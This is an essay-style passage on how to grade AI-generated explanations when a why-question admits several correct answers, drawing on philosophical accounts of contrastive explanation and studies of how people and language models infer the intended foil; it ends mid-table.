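# Grading AI Explanations When a Why-Question Has Several Correct Answers

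## Why one event has many true explanations

Most events have many causes, so the question of why an event happened usually has several true answers. Which answer helps depends on what the asker is comparing the event with. The usual illustration is Willie Sutton, an American who robbed roughly 100 banks between the late 1920s and 1952. As the story goes, someone asked Sutton why he robbed banks and he replied, "Because that's where the money is." Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, point out that his reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, while the asker wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. White, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, tell a version in which the asker is a priest, which makes the intended comparison obvious.

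The exchange almost certainly never happened. Cocheo's *The unexpurgated search for Willie Sutton* quotes Sutton's 1976 memoir, in which he denied saying the line and credited it to a reporter who needed to fill out a story. Liberty Street Economics' *Historical Echoes* (2016), a New York Fed blog post, agrees but relies on Cocheo's research, so it adds little independent support. Sutton also wrote that he would probably have said it if anybody had asked. He then gave another answer: he enjoyed robbing banks, and the money was only "the chips". This second answer addresses the priest's question, and both answers can be true of the same robberies.

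In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis describes a car crash that depended on an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had its own causes, which were also causes of the crash, and between any two links in a causal chain there are further links. Suppose one person blames the bald tyre, another the drunkenness, and a third the upbringing that made the driver reckless. On Lewis's view, they give different answers because different parts of the crash's history matter for their purposes, such as finding something to fix or someone to blame, and not because they disagree about what happened.

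### Facts, foils and contrast classes

Someone who asks "Why did they do that?" assumes that they did it and wants an explanation. The event or outcome that a why-question takes for granted is the *fact*. The *foil* is the alternative the asker has in mind, the Q in "why P rather than Q?". The fact and all the foils under consideration make up the *contrast class*.

People rarely state the foil. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The asker might mean rather than leaving it closed, rather than opening the window, or rather than Michael opening it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is a closed door. It is a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. Nothing in the wording of the question settles which foil is the right one. Until something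 else does, several true answers are left standing. (Listeners are often good at working out the foil from context, and there is experimental work on how they do it.)

A foil can be compatible with the fact it is contrasted with. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton takes the case of a famine in India, which a peasant there may explain by the drought and an official of the World Health Organization may explain by the government's failure to stock enough food. The drought may explain why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, while the missing reserves may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries. A famine in India this year doesn't rule out a famine next year or in another country. So the foil can be an actual case, such as another year or another place, and answering the question then means finding what was different there.

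Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The first main finding is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. A second is that people seldom expect the complete cause of an event and pick out one or two causes from a very large number. The survey is one scholar's reading of the literature, and the paper presents a subset of the publications, which Miller chose for currency and relevance. It supports the view that contrast is central to how people explain things, but it does not measure what share of everyday why-questions has a foil.

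Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the claim because they think some questions are about a plain fact, usually asked out of curiosity, and call for an unbroken chain of causes over time. Lipton says only that many why-questions are contrastive, and Lewis treats a "rather than" clause as one of several ways to indicate what sort of information the asker wants. A grader doesn't have to settle this dispute. Lewis also observes that answers to why-questions are inevitably partial, because an event's whole causal history is too much for anyone to know or tell. So even when a question has no foil, the grader has to know which part of that history the asker wanted.

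### Two things called an "AI explanation"

The phrase "AI explanation" can mean two things. A person may ask an AI system about an event in the world, such as a famine or a crash, and the system gives the event's causes. Or a person may ask about the system's own output, such as why it refused a loan or labeled an image a certain way.

White and colleagues work on the second kind. Their method explains why an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, gave a category a particular probability. In one example, the classifier gave a chest X-ray a probability of 1 for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The method generated a healthy version of the same X-ray as a contrast, and the classifier gave that version a probability of 0. The method then swapped parts of one image for the matching parts of the other to find which parts account for the classification.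 White and colleagues add that several patches of an image may each be enough, alone, to push the probability close to 1. An output, like a crash, can therefore have many true causes.

Foils work the same way for outputs as for events. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. A person asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The person then asks why it did not say octopus. The leg count doesn't answer this question, since an octopus can also have eight, so the program replies that it classifies only arthropods.

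A grader checks an explanation of an event against what happened in the world, but must check an explanation of an output against what happened in the system. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what produced the output. A program could say something accurate about spiders that played no part in its decision to label the picture "spider". Miller similarly distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it, which means giving reasons why the decision is a good one and may leave out how the system reached it. Some questions could be of either kind. "Why does this X-ray show an effusion?" may be about the patient's illness or about the classifier's label, and a correct answer to one may not answer the other.

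### The grading problem

A grader is a person or a model that judges whether an explanation is acceptable. The simplest way to grade is to write down one reference answer and mark anything else wrong. If the reference answer for Lewis's crash is the driver's drunkenness, the grader marks an AI system wrong for naming the bald tyre, even though the crash also depended on the tyre and a mechanic would have wanted to know about it.

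*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives a smaller example of this. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" answers someone who wonders why Elmo drank anything, but not someone who wonders why he chose water over tea, since tea would also have quenched his thirst. "Because he hates tea" answers only the question about tea. If thirst is the only reference answer, a grader will mark the tea answer wrong even when the asker wanted to know why Elmo didn't choose tea.

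Accepting any true cause as a correct answer is too generous. Lewis lists some causes of the crash that would interest hardly anyone: the availability of petrol, the building of the road, and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Lewis thinks it would be strange, but not false, to call the petrol a cause of the crash. If every true cause were accepted, a system could get full marks on every road accident by saying that the car had fuel. Lewis also notes that an explanation can be correct, detailed and new to the listener but still unsatisfactory because it addresses the wrong question.

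A longer list of reference answers does not fix this either if it pools answers to different questions. If the list for the Indian famine includes both the drought and the missing food reserves, a grader using it would accept the drought even when the asker is comparing India with a country that had the same drought. The *answer key*, meaning the set of answers that a grader accepts as correct, has to belong to one question with one stated foil. Hilton (1991), writing about the psychology of causal explanation, similarly says that the proper unit of analysis is the question together with its answer. Hilton's example is the question of why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If the foil is dropping one on North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 the United States did not fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. A grader who took the foil to be an invasion of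 Japan would find that answer irrelevant.

One worry is that this makes correctness a matter of taste. Philosophers raised a version of this worry about the work of Bas van Fraassen, who analysed a why-question as a fact, a contrast class and a "relevance relation" that specifies what sort of answer the asker wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen had put no limits on the relevance relation. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and use it to explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. One could reply that current science rules such relations out, but then separating explanations from other truths depends mostly on accepted background knowledge.

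The objection is much stronger against letting the asker decide what counts as relevant than against letting the asker choose the foil. Van Fraassen's own example is the question of why an electrical conductor is warped, where the asker may be comparing it with another conductor that is straight or with the same conductor before it warped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even traditional theories of explanation can readily accept this dependence on interests, because a contrast only specifies more exactly what needs explaining. Once the asker's interests have fixed the question, the answer depends on the causes, and a grader can test whether a cause accounts for the fact rather than the foil. A cause that does so is a *difference-maker*.

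It also means that a grader can be wrong. If the car had new tyres, a grader who passes "the bald tyre" has made a mistake, whatever the foil. Two graders who pass different answers to an open question may both be right, or one may have accepted a false answer.

### An invented loan decision

Real events make awkward test cases because nobody knows all their causes. The following lender and its applicants are invented, and the lender's rule is simple enough that anyone can check a claim about it by arithmetic. The lender gives each applicant a score:

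score = 3 × income + 2 × years of credit history − 2 × debt

Income and debt are in the lender's own units. The lender approves anyone who scores 10 or more and refuses everyone else. Ana has an income of 4, a credit history of 2 years and a debt of 5. Her score is 12 + 4 − 10 = 6, so the lender refuses her, and she asks why.

She could be comparing herself with Ben, another applicant, or with the average applicant. She could also be comparing this year with last year, when her figures were different.

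| Case | Income | Years of credit history | Debt | Score | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana now | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | Refuse |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 5 | 12 | Approve |
| Ana last year | 4 | 1 | 1 | 12 | Approve |
| Average applicant | 6 | 3 | 4 | 16 | Approve |

In Miller's summary, Van Bouwel and Weber call the comparison with Ben a contrast between objects and the comparison with last year a contrast between times. The average applicant need not be a real person. Because the formula only multiplies each figure by a fixed number and adds up the results, someone with average figures would get the average of everyone's scores.

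Rewriting Ana's question as "Why did the lender refuse me rather than approve me?" does not help much, because all three comparison cases are approvals and so fit this wording. The scores don't single out an explanation either, since Ben and last year's Ana both scored 12 with different figures.

The rewritten question can also turn into a request for advice. A *counterfactual explanation* of a decision describes a small change to the inputs that would have led to another result. For Ana, that is any change worth 4 more points. A contrastive explanation describes what separates two outcomes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns that people often conflate the two, and that the distinction is less clear when a decision has only two possible results, as here. Telling Ana how to get approved next time may help her,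 but it may not explain why Ben got a loan and she did not.

To grade an explanation, such as one of Ana's refusal, the grader first specifies the foil and then tests whether the causes given explain why the event happened instead of the foil. The next steps are to collect grades from people or model judges (language models that act as graders) and measure how far the graders agree. Where they disagree, someone has to separate errors from legitimate differences before it makes sense to set and report a score.

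## Finding out which contrast the question intends

When a question doesn't name its foil, the grader has to infer it from the wording, the situation, and evidence about how other people read such questions.

### What signals a foil

In speech, sentence stress often indicates the foil. "Why did *Adam* eat the apple?" suggests that someone else could have eaten it, while "Why did Adam eat the *apple*?" suggests that he could have eaten some other food. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* spells out several readings of this question, including one in which Satan is the other possible eater. Plain text loses the stress, so a grader reading a transcript has less evidence of the intended contrast than the person who heard the question.

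The wording of a question can also show which contrast it intends. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) describes research by McGill on how people explain choices such as studying chemistry. People tended to explain a roommate's choice by something about the roommate, and their own choice by something about the subject. The gap shrank a lot when the question included a phrase like "you in particular", which invites a comparison with other people. The apparent bias may have arisen partly because people were answering questions with different foils. Even a small word can change what people explain. "A few of the politicians went to the party because..." leads people to give reasons for going, while "Few of the politicians went to the party because..." leads them to give reasons for staying away.

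People who question an AI system sometimes name the foil without asking why. *Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models* (2019) sorts users' questions into ten categories by the contrast each presupposes. The list includes "Why X rather than Y?", "Why not Y?" and remarks like "I think it is X rather than Y". A grader should read the whole exchange, because the foil may be in an earlier message.

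*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that context and the asker's interests matter too. Hilton discusses an example in which a watch breaks when a hammer hits it. The hammer seems to be the obvious explanation unless this happened in a factory that routinely tests its watches with a hammer. In that case, the natural comparison is with the watches that survived the same blow, and a fault in the glass explains more. When Hilton gave people this background, they rated the hammer explanation as less informative, less relevant and less good, but did not change their minds about whether it was true. So a low rating doesn't always mean that the rater thinks an explanation is false.

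Surprise is another clue, since people mostly ask why when something unexpected happens. If a train normally runs at a certain speed with a certain load and doesn't crash, someone who asks why it crashed is probably comparing the crash with those normal journeys, and a bent rail stands out as the difference. Routine events give no such clue. In an experiment by Hilton and Slugoski, participants read that Sally bought something at a supermarket, as almost everyone does and she almost always does. They judged that nothing special about Sally, the shop or the occasion explained the purchase.

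What the asker already knows can change the best answer even when the foil stays the same. The space shuttle Challenger exploded after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Someone who already knows about the cold learns more from hearing about the seals, because without them they can't see why the weather mattered. *Attribution in conversational context* reports experiments on how an asker's knowledge affects the explanations people give. In one of them, people who pay close attention to how they come across (high self-monitors) were no more likely than others to fit their explanations to what the asker knew, and if anything less likely.

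### Kinds of contrast

A list of the usual kinds of contrast helps a grader think of foils that the clues don't suggest. The loan case has contrasts between objects and between times, and Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber also describe contrasts between properties. *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts* (Weber and Van Bouwel, 2009) also distinguishes a contrast with what someone expected from a contrast with an ideal, or norm.

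| Contrast | Example |
|---|---|
| Between properties | Why did John steal a bike rather than something else? |
| Between objects | Why did cholera break out in Miasma City but not in neighbouring Koch City? |
| Between times | Why did Challenger explode on this launch and not on others? |
| With an expectation | Why were only 61% of Belgians aged 15 to 64 working in 2006, rather than the EU average of 64.4%? |
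| With a norm | Why were only 61% working, rather than the EU's target of 70%? |

The two Belgian questions are about the same fact, but people ask them for different reasons. According to Weber and Van Bouwel, someone who expected 64.4% wants to know what they overlooked, while someone who has the 70% target in mind wants to find a cause that will help reach it. An answer for the second person has to name something people can change. The age of the workforce might satisfy the person who was surprised, but it wouldn't help a minister who has to raise the figure. The question about the two fictional cities also calls for a cause people can change. Both cities had heavy rain, but Koch City had built sewers since the last outbreak and Miasma City had not, so Miasma City can act on the answer by building sewers.

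Hilton's list overlaps with this one. An asker may be comparing an event with its not happening, with the normal case, with another choice, with what someone should have done, or with what someone was trying to achieve. A train crash could prompt all five comparisons. Why did the train crash at all? Why did it crash today, when it normally runs safely? Why did the driver take the fast line instead of the slow one? Why did the driver pass a red signal instead of stopping, as the rules require? Why did the emergency brake fail to stop the train? A norm is different from an expectation. If this driver often passed red signals, people who knew that wouldn't be surprised, but they could still ask why the driver didn't follow the rules.

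Besch and Gerstenberg point out that such lists leave open how a listener works out which contrast a particular asker has in mind. They ran an experiment to study this.

### How people guess the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg wrote three versions of each of five short scenarios, for a total of 15 vignettes. In one version of a scenario about a hot room, Frank wants cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would help but opening the window would not. Then Sally opens the window.

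The experiment had 200 participants in the United States, split into four groups of about 50. Everyone read all 15 vignettes and picked one of three options for each. One group saw a why-question, such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and picked what the questioner meant, assuming the questioner knew as much about the scene as they did. The other groups never saw a why-question. One picked what could happen next, before learning what Sally did (prior expectation). Another learned what she did and picked the alternative closest to it (closeness). The last group also learned what she did and picked what could have happened instead (hindsight expectation).

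The 15 vignettes had 45 options in total. For each option, Besch and Gerstenberg compared the percentage of people who chose it as the foil with the percentage who chose it in each of the other groups. Hindsight expectation matched the foil choices best, with a correlation of .82, followed by closeness at .62 and prior expectation at .58. On its own, hindsight expectation accounted for about 67% of the variation in foil choices, and adding the other two measures raised this only to 72%.

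These measures overlap a lot. Prior and hindsight expectation correlated at .86, so their effects are hard to separate. A second analysis, which used individual choices instead of percentages, distinguished them more clearly. Hindsight expectation and closeness both predicted foil choices better than a baseline that treated the three options as equally likely. Prior expectation did worse than the baseline.

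This is probably because readers learn something from the event itself. Before Sally acts, a reader of the hot-room vignette might expect Frank to do something. Once she opens the window, she seems to want to cool the room, and the obvious alternative is turning on the air conditioning. A grader who has to guess a foil should therefore consider what could have happened instead in light of the outcome, rather than what they would have predicted beforehand.

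This experiment had no real asker, however, so no reading of a question could be right or wrong. The results show which foils readers choose, but not how often they choose the one an asker had in mind. The readers also often disagreed with each other, as shown by the measure that Besch and Gerstenberg used to compare people with language models.

### How four language models compared

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes to four language models and collected 50 answers from each model for each vignette. They counted how often a model's most common choice of foil was also the most common human choice. They also calculated the cross-entropy between the human choices and the model's. For a vignette with three options this is

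−(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + p₃ ln q₃)

where each p is the share of people who chose an option and each q is the share of the model's answers that went to it, after a small adjustment to avoid zeros. A lower score means a closer match. A model gets a high score if it rarely picks an option that many people picked.

| | Matches with the most common human choice | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 1.65 |
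| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 2.63 |
| Half of the people against the other half | not reported | 0.86 |
| Guessing evenly among three options | about 5 of 15 | 1.10 |

The last row is a calculation that isn't from the paper. If every q is one third, the score is ln 3, or about 1.10, whatever people chose. All four models did worse than that, including the two that usually matched the most common human choice. This can happen when a model gives the same answer nearly every time and people are divided. Suppose 60% of people choose one option and the model chooses it in all 50 answers. The model scores perfectly on the first measure, but its cross-entropy is about 1.87 because q is close to zero for what the other 40% chose.

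The human score of 0.86 is not very low either. If readers split 65%, 25% and 10% among three foils, the score would be about the same. The real splits must have varied between vignettes, and part of the score comes from chance differences between the two halves. Still, a grader who always picks the most popular foil will often disagree with a sizeable minority of readers.

The models' choices of foil were also only loosely related to their own answers about what could have happened instead. Those answers accounted for 37% of the variation in GPT-5.2's foil choices, 31% in Llama's, 16% in Mistral's and 3% in Qwen's. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models' choices can resemble human ones without relying on the same kind of inference. This conclusion concerns how the models work internally, but the experiment measured only their outputs. It also restricted each answer to a single letter,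 and they suggest that future work could have models write out their reasoning.

For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a model would notice that a question is ambiguous and ask what the person meant. For now, Besch and Gerstenberg advise that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence behind it is narrow. The participants and models chose from preset foils instead of coming up with their own. Everything was in writing, so they had no vocal stress or tone to go on. There were only five underlying scenarios, all about one person's action in a particular situation, so the results may not carry over to questions about famines or loan decisions. The models are also dated. Mistral-7B is from 2023 and Llama-3.1 from 2024, and OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.2. Anyone who wants a current model to guess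 foils should look for a later test or rerun this one, since the materials, data and code are public.

### Building an explanation around a likely foil

An AI system can also guess the foil first and build its explanation around it. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggests pilates. Many people would choose resistance training, so the explanation says that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would list everything in favour of pilates, including benefits that resistance training also has.

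To predict the foil, Buçinca and colleagues trained a simple model on the choices of people who had no AI help. The foil was the exercise this model ranked highest, excluding the one the AI suggested. The analysis covered 628 participants in five groups. Each person did five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. They measured learning as the share of correct answers in the last five tasks, adjusted for performance in the first five.

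| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the predicted foil | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, made first | 43% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen foil | 41% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than people who got ordinary explanations. They were about as accurate during the 14 tasks (56% versus 58%), and both groups followed the AI's wrong suggestions about 58% of the time.

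Using a participant's own choice as the foil removes the need to guess, but the group that got these foils did not learn significantly more than the group with ordinary explanations, and its learning did not differ significantly from that of the group with predicted foils. It also reported feeling less competent, less in control and less connected to the AI than the group with predicted foils. This is not a clean test of asking against guessing, because these participants also got their explanation later, after committing to an answer, and got an ordinary explanation if they had chosen the same exercise as the AI.

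The advantage of the predicted foil over a random one was uncertain (p = .09). Buçinca and colleagues think this is partly because even a random exercise was usually a reasonable option. They also found that people's choices varied widely, so a single predicted foil must have been wrong for many of them. They expect predictions fitted to each person to work better. The study used one task, online workers and a short time span. It measured what people learned, not whether each explanation answered the question the person had in mind.

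### Four ways to fix the foil

The surest way is to write the foil into the question, which test builders can do because they choose the questions. Ana, the refused applicant in the invented loan case, would ask, "Why did the lender refuse me when it approved Ben?" Adding "rather than not" is not enough, as her case showed. Miller reports Lipton's argument that explaining why something happened rather than not happening amounts to giving all of its causes. But if the question states the foil, the test no longer measures whether a system can work out the foil for itself. If that ability matters, the test can include a second version of each question without the foil, and the grader can report the two results separately.

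If the question came from a real person who can still be reached, the grader can ask them which contrast they meant. It is best to ask before they see the explanation, which might suggest a new comparison to them. An open question, such as "What did you expect instead?", avoids steering them towards a foil from a list. Miller warns that getting someone to state a foil may be difficult or even infeasible. The exercise study also suggests that people can dislike having to commit themselves first, although answering one short question is much less work than making a decision.

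An AI system may also ask which contrast the question intends. If Ana asks why the lender refused her and the system replies "Compared with whom?", it hasn't yet given an explanation to grade. The grader needs a rule for such replies before grading starts. A fair one is to answer with a foil chosen in advance and grade the system's next reply.

When the grader can't ask which contrast was intended, as with old chat logs or questions about history, they can list the plausible foils and grade the explanation against each. *A pragmatist approach to the plurality of explanations in International Relations Theory*, by De Langhe, Weber and Van Bouwel, discusses a case that shows why this is useful. In 1962 the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba and responded with a blockade. Graham Allison's well-known study gave three explanations of the crisis, all based on the same evidence, so checking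 the facts more closely would not single one out. De Langhe and colleagues propose narrowing them down by specifying what the explanation is for.

Parts of Allison's explanations also fit different foils. The Air Force could not guarantee that an air strike would destroy all the missiles, while the Navy had a procedure ready for a blockade. That helps explain why Kennedy chose a blockade rather than an air strike, but not why he chose it rather than diplomacy. Republicans had made Cuba an issue in the coming elections, which put pressure on him to respond strongly. That helps explain why he didn't choose diplomacy, but not why he didn't choose an air strike, which would also have been a strong response. A grader with only one foil in mind would reject one of these answers, but a grader who lists both can accept each answer for the foil it fits, and should record that foil. The grader has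 to write the list before reading any explanations, or they will be tempted to add a foil just to rescue a weak answer.

The remaining option is to weight the foils by how often people choose them. This makes sense when a question will reach many people, no single asker matters more than the rest, and the grader needs one overall score. It takes more work because someone has to get the weights from a survey like Besch and Gerstenberg's. It is a poor choice for grading an answer to one person's question. If Ana is comparing herself with Ben, it doesn't matter that most applicants would think of the average borrower. The cross-entropy results are also a reason to check any weights taken from a language model against people's choices, since a model may give nearly all the weight to one foil when readers are split. Survey participants should see the question with the same surrounding conversation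 as the AI system did, because without it they may choose different foils.

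## Testing whether a cause answers the contrast

After fixing the foil, the grader has to decide whether the causes in an explanation account for the fact rather than the foil. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this. Causes that plainly don't answer the question can pass some of them, so it matters which test the grader uses.

### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen's *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980) defines a why-question as a triple ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩. Pₖ is the *topic*, the fact to be explained. X = {P₁, …, Pₖ, …} is the contrast class, and R is the relevance relation, or the kind of reason the asker wants. An answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives such an answer is committed to four claims: the topic is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A is the right kind of reason.

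The relevance relation, the kind of reason wanted, is easy to overlook. Van Fraassen imagines someone asking him why he got up at seven. If they want to know what led up to it, he can say the milkman's clatter woke him. If they want a motive, he would say he didn't really have one and got up from habit. The foil, staying in bed, is the same both times. Similarly, "Why does the blood circulate?" can call for a cause (the heart pumps it) or a function (it carries oxygen to the tissues). An answer key should therefore state both the foil and the kind of reason wanted, which is a cause in the case of Ana, the refused loan applicant.

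Some why-questions rest on a false assumption. It makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis, if they both have it, and the right response is to correct the asker. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) gives a milder example. Someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, but Adam meant to eat both and started with the apple because it was nearer. A good answer begins by saying that he meant to eat both. If the answer key lists only causes, a grader may fail a system for correcting a false assumption.

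Other questions can't be answered. Only a small proportion of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis. On van Fraassen's view, as described in *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016), we can explain why John rather than his brothers got paresis if only John had syphilis. But we should reject the question of why John got it rather than other people with untreated syphilis, because medicine has no answer. Physics can likewise give the probability that a uranium atom will decay, but it can't explain why a particular atom decayed now and not later. A system that names a cause in reply to such a question has probably made it up, and the answer key should say that there is no known difference.

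The answer "no reason" can be informative too. Lewis imagines someone asking why a CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, and being told it was a coincidence. This tells the asker that no plot led to it, which may be what they wanted to know.

### Is the answer true, and does it favour the fact?

Van Fraassen judges an answer, "because A", by how likely A is to be true, how far A favours the topic over the alternatives, and how A compares with other answers to the same question. He says he is less confident about these criteria than about his account of why-questions.

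The grader first considers whether A is true. If background knowledge rules A out, the answer fails. Otherwise, the grader judges how probable A is. AI explanations often list several causes, so it is best to check each one separately. Lewis points out that when an account of an event's causes is false, many or few of its parts may still be true.

To judge whether A favours the topic, the grader has to set aside the knowledge that the topic is true. Otherwise the topic's probability is 1 with or without A, and no answer could make a difference. The grader should ask how likely the topic and the foil would have looked to someone who knew the general circumstances but not the outcome. Van Fraassen admits that neither he nor the other theorists he discusses can say much about which circumstances to include, so two careful graders could choose different ones and reach different verdicts.

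A good answer doesn't have to make the fact more likely. Suppose Maya usually takes the bus or the train to work and sometimes stays home. One day a storm blocks most of the railway and slows the buses, and she takes the bus. The probabilities might be as follows.

| | On an ordinary day | Given the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bus (the fact) | 40% | 30% |
| Takes the train | 40% | 10% |
| Stays at home | 20% | 60% |

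The storm made Maya less likely to take the bus. But it raised the odds of the bus against the train from 1:1 to 3:1, so it is a good answer to "Why did she take the bus rather than the train?" It is a bad answer to "Why did she take the bus rather than stay at home?", because the odds of the bus against staying at home fell from 2:1 to 1:2.

Van Fraassen's own example has 1,000 possible outcomes. Before the answer, ten of them, including the topic, have a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. After the answer, the topic has a probability of only 0.090, but it stands well clear of every alternative. (The probability he prints for each alternative, 0.00001, is too small, since the total would then be only about 0.1. If the 999 alternatives share the remaining 0.91 equally, each gets about 0.0009, and the topic is about 99 times as likely as any of them.)

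A cause can make both the actual outcome and the alternative less likely only if there are at least three possibilities. Suppose someone asks why a poison ivy plant is alive and is told, "It was sprayed with defoliant." If the only alternative is that the plant is dead, anything that makes it less likely to be alive makes it more likely to be dead. The spraying affects the plant's chance of survival, but it doesn't explain why the plant survived.

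A cause can also fail to show up in overall percentages. In an example that van Fraassen takes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, smokers are no more likely than people in general to have heart disease, because they exercise more. Among people who exercise, the probability of heart disease is 1/6 for smokers and 1/8 for the group as a whole. Among people who don't, the figures are 1 and 3/4. Smoking raises the probability in both groups, so van Fraassen accepts "because Tom smokes" as an answer that favours heart disease, though a grader who looked only at the overall figures would reject it.

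### Does another answer make it irrelevant?

An answer can also seem to favour the fact only because it is correlated with something else. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a lower proportion of women than men because women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, so "Because she is a woman" only seemed to explain why Janet didn't get in.

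Suppose that Janet applied to study history and that the department turned down 80% of the men and 80% of the women who applied. Once we know where she applied, learning that she is a woman doesn't change the probability that she was refused. In the standard term, her choice of department *screens off* her sex from the refusal. Formally, B screens off A from P if

Prob(P given A and B) = Prob(P given B)

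Screening off helps a grader spot things that accompany a cause but aren't causes themselves. Cani mentions the familiar example of a barometer. A storm is more likely when the reading is low, but changes in the atmosphere produce both the low reading and the storm. Once we know about those changes, the reading doesn't affect how likely we should think a storm is.

The criterion can also lead a grader to reject good answers. Suppose we already know that Paul murdered Peter, and someone asks what physically killed Peter. "A heavy blow to the head" is a good answer. The fact that Paul is a murderer doesn't compete with it, because the asker wants a different kind of reason. A more precise answer, such as one that gives the force of the blow, would screen off the simpler one, but this only makes the simpler one less complete. Van Fraassen concludes that an answer that screens off another, without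 being screened off by it, is better in some respect. A grader then has a reason to prefer the better answer, but not always a reason to fail the other.

Van Fraassen has no formula for combining these criteria and doubts that a single number would be very useful. It makes sense for a grader to record truth and relevance separately, because a false explanation and a true one that addresses the wrong foil might get the same low score even though the system's developers would need to fix different things.

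### Three accounts of "rather than"

Graders rarely have reliable probabilities for an event, so they often need a test that works directly with causes. Lipton compares three accounts of what it takes to explain why P happened rather than Q.

On the *exclusion* account, which Lipton connects with the philosopher Dennis Temple, we answer "Why P rather than Q?" by explaining why P happened and then pointing out that, since P happened, Q could not have. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes Temple's view slightly differently, as the claim that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?" In both versions, the foil, Q, contributes very little to the explanation.

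The exclusion account fails when the foil is compatible with the fact. If Smith has paresis and Jones doesn't, Smith's paresis didn't prevent Jones from getting it. But we can still explain the difference if only Smith had untreated syphilis.

The exclusion account also fails when the fact does rule out the foil. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs especially well. The altitude may explain why he beat Christie, who has no such advantage, but it can't explain why he beat Williams, who is also good at altitude. Johnson's win ruled out a win by either rival, so on the exclusion account an explanation that works for one should work for the other. Shan makes a similar point about the 2016 US presidential election. Winning a majority of the electoral votes explains why Donald Trump became president, but someone who asks why Trump rather than Hillary Clinton became president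 wants to know why he won that majority and she didn't.

A contrast is sometimes easier to explain than the fact alone. Gijsbers discusses Lipton's example of going to see the play *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* because he prefers contemporary plays. This preference doesn't explain why Lipton went out at all, but it doesn't need to, because the question assumes that he went to one of the two plays. A grader shouldn't mark an explanation down for not explaining what the question already assumes.

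Lewis's account gives the foil a larger role. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we need a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. In 1979 Lewis went to Monash University in Australia rather than to Oxford. Monash's invitation explains the choice because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. His wish to go where he had good friends doesn't explain it, because he had good friends in both places and the wish would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

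But suppose Oxford had invited him as well. The invitation from Monash would no longer explain why he chose Monash, but it would still meet Lewis's condition, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Similarly, if Smith and Jones both had syphilis, Smith's syphilis would not explain why only he got paresis, but it would still meet the condition because it would not have caused paresis in Jones. And if Egypt had no food reserves either, India's lack of reserves would not explain why there was a famine in India rather than Egypt. It would still meet the condition, because it would not have caused a famine in Egypt.

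The account still fails if it requires a type of cause, rather than a particular cause, that would not have brought about the foil. This version correctly rules out the Monash invitation as an explanation of why Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford when both universities invited him. But it also rules out the invitation when only Monash invited him, even though the invitation then explains the contrast. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so invitations as a type fail the test.

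Under Lipton's *difference condition*, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Lipton models this on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds causes by comparing a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't. If the only relevant difference between Smith and Jones is that Smith had syphilis, we can infer that syphilis is a cause of paresis. Lipton uses the same comparison to explain an effect whose causes we already know.

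The table compares the three accounts on these cases. For the exclusion account, we assume that the proposed cause is enough by itself to explain the fact.

| Fact and foil | Proposed cause | Does it explain the contrast? | Exclusion | Lewis | Lipton |
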